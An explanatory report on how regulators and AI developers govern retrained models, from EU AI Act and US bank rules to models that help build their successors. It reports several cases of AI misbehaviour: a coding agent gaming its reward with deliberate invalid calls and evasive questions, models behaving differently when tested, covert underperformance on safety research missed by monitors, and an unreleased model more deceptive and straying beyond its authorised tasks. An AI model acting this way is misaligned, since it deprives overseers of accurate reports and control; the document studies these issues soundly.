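The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets binding duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI in many medical devices and other listed uses, such as deciding whether a person is creditworthy. A hospital's sepsis model would probably be covered. The card issuer's fraud model probably would not, because the entry on credit makes an exception for detecting financial fraud.

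Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) demands a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change, made after the system's release, that meets two conditions:

- the provider did not foresee or plan the change in the original assessment;
- the change affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose.

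Article 43(4) covers systems that continue to learn in use. A change to such a system or its performance is not a substantial modification if the provider predetermined it at the original assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

In a hypothetical example, the provider of a sepsis model has documented plans to retrain it monthly on adult patients and keep its sensitivity at 0.70 or higher. A retrained model with a sensitivity of 0.72 needs no new assessment. Extending the model to children changes its intended purpose, so it does require one. Unplanned changes are harder to judge, such as a new training method that raises sensitivity for most patients but lowers it for those over 80. The need for a new assessment then depends on whether the system still complies, and the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy.

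A new assessment doesn't always involve an outsider. Independent bodies assess most high-risk medical devices, but under Article 43, providers assess their own systems for credit scoring and most other listed uses. A bank that substantially modifies its own credit model would therefore do the new assessment itself.

Hospitals and other users can acquire the provider's duties by accident. In *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, Khan and Saeed (2026) explain that Article 25 gives the duties of a high-risk provider to any organisation that substantially modifies a system built on a general-purpose model. They also note that the company supplying the underlying model may retrain it, which changes how a medical product behaves even though neither its maker nor the hospital has changed anything. Makers other than the largest companies may have little power to demand documentation from this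 supplier, so Khan and Saeed recommend requiring it in the purchase contract.

### Human oversight and feedback loops in the Act

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. For certain systems that identify people from biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

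All these powers concern a system that is already running, and Article 14 does not require a person to approve a retrained model. A doctor who can ignore a sepsis alarm has the oversight the article describes, even if the model behind the alarm changed overnight and nobody at the hospital approved the new version. A provider may include an approval step in its documented plan, and would then have to follow it.

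Article 15(4) requires providers of systems that continue to learn to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, and to take suitable measures against any such feedback loops. For the sepsis alarm, a suitable measure could be a record of which warnings led to treatment. For a credit model, it could be a small random sample of loans to people the model would have rejected. The Act leaves the choice of measure to the provider and doesn't specify how much a model's decisions may distort its own training data.

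These duties do not apply yet, because the EU postponed them in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Khan and Saeed report that the amendment also lets the Commission limit some of the Act's requirements for such products where existing product law protects people equally well.

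The postponement gives the Commission more time to write the guidelines that Article 96 requires on what counts as a substantial modification. In September 2026, Khan and Saeed still described the supporting guidance and technical standards as evolving. Until these are settled, the safest course for a provider is to document every kind of retraining it may want, with numerical limits.

### Permitted updates that confuse their users

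An update can be legal and still mislead the people who rely on the system. Suppose a nurse has learned that a certain combination of temperature and blood pressure sets off the sepsis alarm, but after a retraining it no longer does. The nurse can't tell whether the model has learned something about such patients or its cut-off has moved, as it did in one of AEGIS's retrainings.

*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) uses the term in its title for a user's inability to understand why a new version of a model gives a different answer to the same input. This differs from the complaint that a model is a black box. A nurse may never have known how the old model worked but had learned from experience when to trust it, and an update can make that experience misleading.

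Average accuracy is a poor guide to how much users will notice a model change. If two versions of an alarm are each wrong for 10% of patients, but for different patients, the versions disagree on 20% of patients. A test that compares only error rates would show no change.

Ferrario and Hatherley argue that the AI Act is too coarse to solve this. It identifies changes large enough to need a new assessment, but many smaller changes can also alter how people ought to use the system. Users would be overwhelmed if they were told about every change, but without any notice they would rely on outdated experience. Stopping updates would let the model's performance degrade. They propose a second, lower threshold for changes, above which the provider would tell affected users what has changed.

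For the sepsis model, such a rule might require a message to ward staff whenever a retrained model would have given a different alarm for more than 5% of last month's patients. The message could show a few of those patients' readings, with the old and new results side by side. The provider can calculate the percentage before release, without waiting to learn which patients had sepsis. Ferrario and Hatherley illustrate their proposal with a medical example but don't test whether such messages help. Too many messages would cause the same fatigue as false alarms.

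The FDA already recommends that makers update the labelling with a description of each change, the data behind it and the device's current performance. This helps a hospital's technical staff, but a nurse can't tell from average performance figures which patients the new version treats differently.

### US banks after April 2026

American bank supervisors publish guidance on how banks should manage the risk from models, but they don't approve individual models before banks use them. For 15 years the main text was a letter known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued the same guidance, which is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

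Under SR 26-2, a bank generally validates a model before first using it. How often the bank revalidates it depends partly on how often and how much the model changes. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism by experts who know the subject, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough standing to get the model changed. If results fall outside the bank's own performance thresholds, the bank may need to adjust or rebuild the model. The guidance does not specify those thresholds.

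It isn't enforceable either. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the scope because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) confirms the exclusion and says the agencies plan to request information on how banks use such systems. For now, each bank has to determine the controls through its own risk management.

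The guidance may cover only part of a retraining loop. It covers a conventional fraud model, including new versions produced by an AI agent, but it appears not to cover the agent that decides when to retrain the model or chooses its inputs. A bank could carefully validate each new model without ever examining the agent that proposes them. If the agent learns to propose models that do well on the bank's tests but not on live payments, the cause lies in the agent, which appears to be outside the guidance.

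Akhtyamov argues that rules on model risk assume a distinct version with an owner, a test result and an approval, and that a system that continuously modifies itself leaves none of these to inspect. His simulated lender changes only the instructions and rules around a fixed model, so each edit is a readable change to a text, with a recorded cause and test. A supervisor can therefore see what the lender changed, but the agent may still behave differently if the company hosting the underlying model alters it. No supervisor has reviewed how Akhtyamov matches his design to the rules.

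The OCC (2026) has written a framework for bank examiners that covers what the OCC calls "Super Intelligence", including agents, in lending, payments and fraud detection, with sections on human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop controls, testing and performance monitoring. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, has published questions and risk tiers for AI inspections. State attorneys general want Congress to go further, and *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) contrasts their demand with the federal agencies' decision to leave agents out of their guidance.

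### Missing numbers and missing approvals

The three main sets of rules divide the responsibility differently:

| | US medical devices | EU high-risk systems | Large US banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the performance limits? | The maker, subject to FDA review | The provider | The bank |
| What happens to planned retraining? | It goes ahead if it follows the plan | It goes ahead if the original documentation covers it | The bank decides how much validation it needs |
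| Does a person have to approve each new model before release? | The plan may allow automatic installation | Article 14 does not require it | The guidance recommends independent challenge but no fixed step |
| Are the rules binding? | The law is, the guidance is not | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | No |

None of these regulators gives a general figure for how much accuracy a retrained model may lose. That is reasonable, because a loss that is tolerable in a model that sorts insurance letters could kill people if the model monitored sepsis patients. But it means that the organisation with the most to gain from an easy test usually writes it. The FDA is in the best position to object, since it reviews the test criteria before authorising a plan.

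Regulators could improve on this by requiring each maker to publish its limits and justify them by the harm a loss would cause. They wouldn't have to choose the numbers themselves. Fibresolve's margin of 10 percentage points might not have met that requirement, because it came from the width of a confidence interval. Makers may object that publishing the limits would help competitors, but a hospital can't judge an updated device without knowing how much worse it is allowed to become.

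Not requiring approval for each update is easier to defend, because reviewers may catch very little in routine updates and a legal duty to approve each one would mainly produce records. Experts would probably be more useful reviewing the plan before any retraining and asking which patients the acceptance test leaves out.

That defence works only for changes that were foreseen when the plan was written. A candidate may pass its test but behave unlike any earlier version, for instance by giving a fifth of patients a different result, and the plan may have no provision for that. A good plan would send such a candidate to a named person, and regulators could ask for that clause without demanding a signature on every release.

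Rules about changes also miss failures that happen when nobody changes the model. If a hospital's patient population changes and the maker never retrains the model, the device can get steadily worse without raising the question of whether it needs a new application. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release. In the United States, the powers to do this are still under debate. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress has told the FDA to report which legal changes it would need to oversee the performance of AI devices in use. In September 2025, the agency asked the public how best to measure that performance.

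## AI developers whose models help train their successors

The rules for medical devices and bank models assume that people design the retraining. At AI companies, models now do part of that design. Three easily confused practices leave people very different amounts of control. A company can update a product's model based on how customers use it. It can have AI agents write the code and run the experiments behind its next model, while people decide what to work on. Or it could let an AI system design and train its own successor without human direction, which is full recursive self-improvement. Companies already do the first two, and some expect the third within a few years.

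### Retraining a coding model on its users' reactions

Cursor sells a program in which software developers write code with AI help, and its staff have described its retraining in unusual detail. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a model that suggests the next edit as a developer types. It handles over 400 million requests a day, and the developers' choices to accept or reject its suggestions become training data. The method is reinforcement learning, in which training makes highly rewarded actions more likely. In a simplified version of Cursor's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If p is the chance that the developer accepts, a suggestion earns on average

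0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by showing nothing when p is below 25%. The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and developers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the benefit was fewer interruptions.

This method needs data from the exact version that Cursor is training, so the company has to release each version to users before it can calculate the next update. In 2025, each step took 1.5 to 2 hours. Customers are therefore exposed to the model during training, whereas a card issuer can finish training a model before using it on any customer.

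*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, published by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in March 2026, describes the same approach for Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. Software collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions, converts the users' reactions into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. It then tests the new version, including on Cursor's own CursorBench, and Cursor releases the version if there is no significant regression. A cycle takes about five hours, which allows more than 30 releases a week. At that pace, an undetectable loss of a tenth of a percentage point per version would add up to more than three points in a week, so Cursor also needs to compare new versions with a fixed older one.

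Composer also learned two ways to exploit the reward during training. Cursor originally discarded sessions in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, to avoid the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it could not be penalised for code it had not written. The team noticed in its monitoring that the rate of editing had begun to fall and changed the reward.

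Both exploits resemble the card issuer's problem with blocked payments, where the data contain no outcome for the cases that matter. They also make some of Cursor's results harder to interpret. In a live comparison, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. A model that avoided difficult edits could improve the first figure without becoming more useful, so readers also need to see the number of edits.

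Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use, because real users complain where a simulated test would record a higher score. But complaints only expose faults that users notice and dislike, so they would not have caught the flattery in the GPT-4o update, which early users seemed to like. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and behaves differently in the simulation. Live training avoids this problem, but the same ability could make tests before release less reliable.

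Nobody can examine 30 versions a week closely, so people at Cursor stay on the loop, choosing the reward, watching the measurements and repairing what goes wrong. This pace also depends on feedback arriving quickly, currently within an hour of an edit. Cursor expects users to give its agents longer tasks and check on them less often, which would bring back some of the feedback delays that card issuers face.

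### Agents that write the code and run the experiments

Cursor's loop improves one product by a method that people designed. Larger developers also use their models to improve the method. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, divides building a new model into engineering (writing code and running the training) and research (deciding which experiments to run and interpreting them). In May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

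Claude is strongest when someone else sets the goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code run 4 times faster.

Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

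Evidence about models' judgement is weaker. Anthropic asked models what they would have done next at 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course. A second Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated the model's suggestion above the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The increase is informative, but the percentages don't show how models compare with researchers in general, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had made a poor choice.

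According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. This ratio measures effort, and a day of an agent's work may be worth much more or less than a person's. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 in late August. OpenAI also announced that it had met its goal of building an automated research intern. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI's next goal, for March 2028, is an automated researcher that could set its own research questions.

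By September 2026, OpenAI had largely automated the training of new experimental models, according to an employee's account reported in *What "RSI" means* (Scribner, 2026). People direct the experiments, and AI systems run them and correct much of their own work. Anthropic said that AI leads about 26% of its research and development and collaborates on 90%.

People at both companies still choose the problems. At Anthropic they also decide which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. These are the most consequential decisions, but they depend on work that people check less and less. If an engineer adds eight times as much code and spends the same time reviewing it, each line gets an eighth as much review time. An automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change at Anthropic. In a retrospective test, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's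 chat service, so it is more useful as an addition to other checks than as a replacement for them.

The danger is greatest when a model works on the tests and monitors for its successors. In this work, an operator would normally separate those who propose a change from those who approve it. In *An Alien Mind* (September 2026), Pachocki described GPT-6 Astra as significantly better aligned than its predecessor. OpenAI later reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that the model had done worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that its monitors had mostly missed this.

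Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had already warned that the company's main monitoring method, reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, was becoming less dependable. Models now mix this reasoning with messages and tool use that OpenAI has to supervise, are getting better at manipulating the reasoning, and can do more without writing anything down.

### Where routine development ends

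Since AI already does so much of the work, a rule about recursive self-improvement has to limit how much it may do. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, is trying to find such a rule through its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*. It began the project in August 2026 with the Future of Life Institute and a grant of $875,000, as it announced in *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). The institute wants to identify risk thresholds that developers can act on, and to set out who should monitor self-improving systems and when to escalate.

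The institute defines recursive self-improvement as a process in which an AI system improves its own architecture, training process or code in ways that make it meaningfully more capable, and the improved version then makes further improvements. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson proposes to separate routine development from recursive self-improvement and to ask which configurations need stronger safeguards. The focus on configurations is sensible because it directs attention to what a system can change and what happens next, rather than to how intelligent it is.

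Among the systems in earlier sections, the fraud model that retrains every night clearly falls outside the definition, because detecting fraud better does not make it better at retraining. Composer is harder to classify. Users' reactions improve it automatically, but a better Composer speeds up the next round of improvement only if Cursor's engineers use it to improve the training system. Claude already meets much of the definition, because it writes most of the code Anthropic uses to build the next Claude.

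Anthropic would not call this full recursive self-improvement, because it reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its successor fully autonomously. The institute's definition does not mention autonomy. Each choice has a drawback:

- If the line is full autonomy, a company can stay below it by having somebody approve each step, even if that person refuses almost nothing and slows nothing down.
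- If the line is any substantial contribution by AI, the leading developers crossed it some time ago, and the rule no longer separates ordinary work from dangerous work.

A line based on results, such as the speed of progress, avoids both problems, but the results take time to measure. The institute expects recursive self-improvement to come through many compounding steps rather than one breakthrough, and acknowledges there is no consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring or a pause.

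Other critics doubt the concept. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calls it speculative and asks what the "self" in the phrase refers to. The question is fair, since people, purchased chips and several different models all take part in the process, but a regulator can care about how fast the process runs without answering it. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, raises the more serious objection that there are not even clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes. Without them, a developer may learn from a crossed threshold that something has changed and still not know whether to continue.

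### What Anthropic's threshold measures

The most precise public line is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Under version 3.4, in force since July, Anthropic will consider its threshold for automated research met in either of two situations. One is that its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has these conditions:

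- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research.
- The rate is also double the fastest it has observed without such contributions over at least three model generations.
- It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power, so that continuing the trend would probably bring even greater acceleration.

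Doubling the rate of progress here means making two years' progress in one. Because progress multiplies, this squares the yearly growth factor instead of doubling it. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a normal year, for a combined factor of 9. Doubling the rate raises that to 9 × 9 = 81. If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms have to improve by a factor of 27, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one.

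Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, extends this reasoning to the researchers. Better algorithms require both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, making algorithmic progress two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much labour. New ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra roughly estimates that AI's current effect is equivalent to a tenfold increase in labour. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold, but such reports are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that an earlier survey of Anthropic staff provided little evidence, partly because people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up.

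### Whether Anthropic has crossed it

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence they found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping competitors. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the published figures. On Anthropic's combined benchmark index, scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration.

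Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, but the published numbers leave room for doubt. The current rate of progress is about 1.9 times the historical rate. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would have run at about 1.2 times the historical rate, which makes the current rate only about 1.6 times the rate expected without AI. The policy requires a doubling relative to both. This calculation may take METR's guess more literally than METR intends, but it shows how much the answer depends on which rate is used for comparison.

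Small differences in the estimated acceleration matter near the threshold, which is a factor of 2. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration below this. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the report, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. Available measurements are not precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

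Anthropic's position then changed, as Zinner shows from the documents the company filed with the SEC before going public. In the 2 November version, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

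Using a forecast is reasonable, since benchmark scores reflect finished research. Anthropic admitted in the filings that it had previously noticed an acceleration only after it happened. But outsiders cannot check the forecast, because the redactions also cover METR's evidence about future models. Salvaggio points out that the METR assessment appeared shortly before a share sale in which Anthropic sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion. A company in that position may gain if investors believe its research is speeding up, so the missing evidence matters more than usual.

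### What crossing the threshold triggers

Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. Under its policy, the company plans to:

- complete ambitious research projects on protecting its systems against the best-resourced attackers;
- keep central logs of all critical AI development, and use AI to search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or models, and training that departs from its published principles;
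- assess its models' behaviour systematically, including by examining their internal workings;
- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programme together;
- report on all of this, subject to review by at least one outside expert body.

According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company completed its goal for testing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons on 6 October, before it declared the threshold met. The plan to search the logs with AI deserves the closest outside review because of the risk of shared blind spots.

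The policy also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry. One is that a developer should make a strong argument that its models have not acquired dangerous goals, while allowing for the possibility that AI systems have manipulated the evidence. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's earlier policy included a commitment to pause. Anthropic now argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The argument has some force, but every competitor could use it to justify continuing, and the limit would then be little more than a warning. OpenAI says it will advocate for international standards on when development should slow or stop, which would address the problem if governments adopted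 them.

The contrast with ordinary retraining is considerable:

| | Performance limit in ordinary retraining | Anthropic's threshold for automated research |
|---|---|---|
| What crosses it | A model that performs too badly | Models that are too capable, or progress that is too fast |
| What it is compared with | The current model or a fixed earlier one | Progress without significant help from AI |
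| When the result is known | When enough labels arrive | After months of progress, or earlier by forecast |
| What follows | The software can reject the candidate or roll back | More security, monitoring and reporting, while development continues |

The best feature of Anthropic's threshold is its baseline for the pace of progress. The baseline excludes periods when AI contributed much to research, so it stays fixed as progress speeds up.

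Neither kind of limit can replace the other. A series of successors could cross the speed threshold because they passed every performance test, and a developer far below that threshold could still release a model that deceives its users.

### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

People at OpenAI stopped the GPT-6.1 Astra update before it reached the public. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company had abandoned a release planned for October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

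The deciding limit was a standard for behaviour, much like an acceptance test, rather than a limit on the speed of research. This standard worked better than the release process that let the sycophantic GPT-4o update through. The decision also fits Pachocki's statement, three weeks before the Reuters report, that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common.

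But withholding a model from release protects only the public. A model that helps train its successor works inside the company, where it can have access to training code and the tests for later models even if it is never released. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by requiring the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of this kind than those it has already analysed publicly. By then the model may have been at work for a month or more. Models that do research should have to pass the acceptance test before their first internal use, and a candidate that fails should have no access to the training of the next model.
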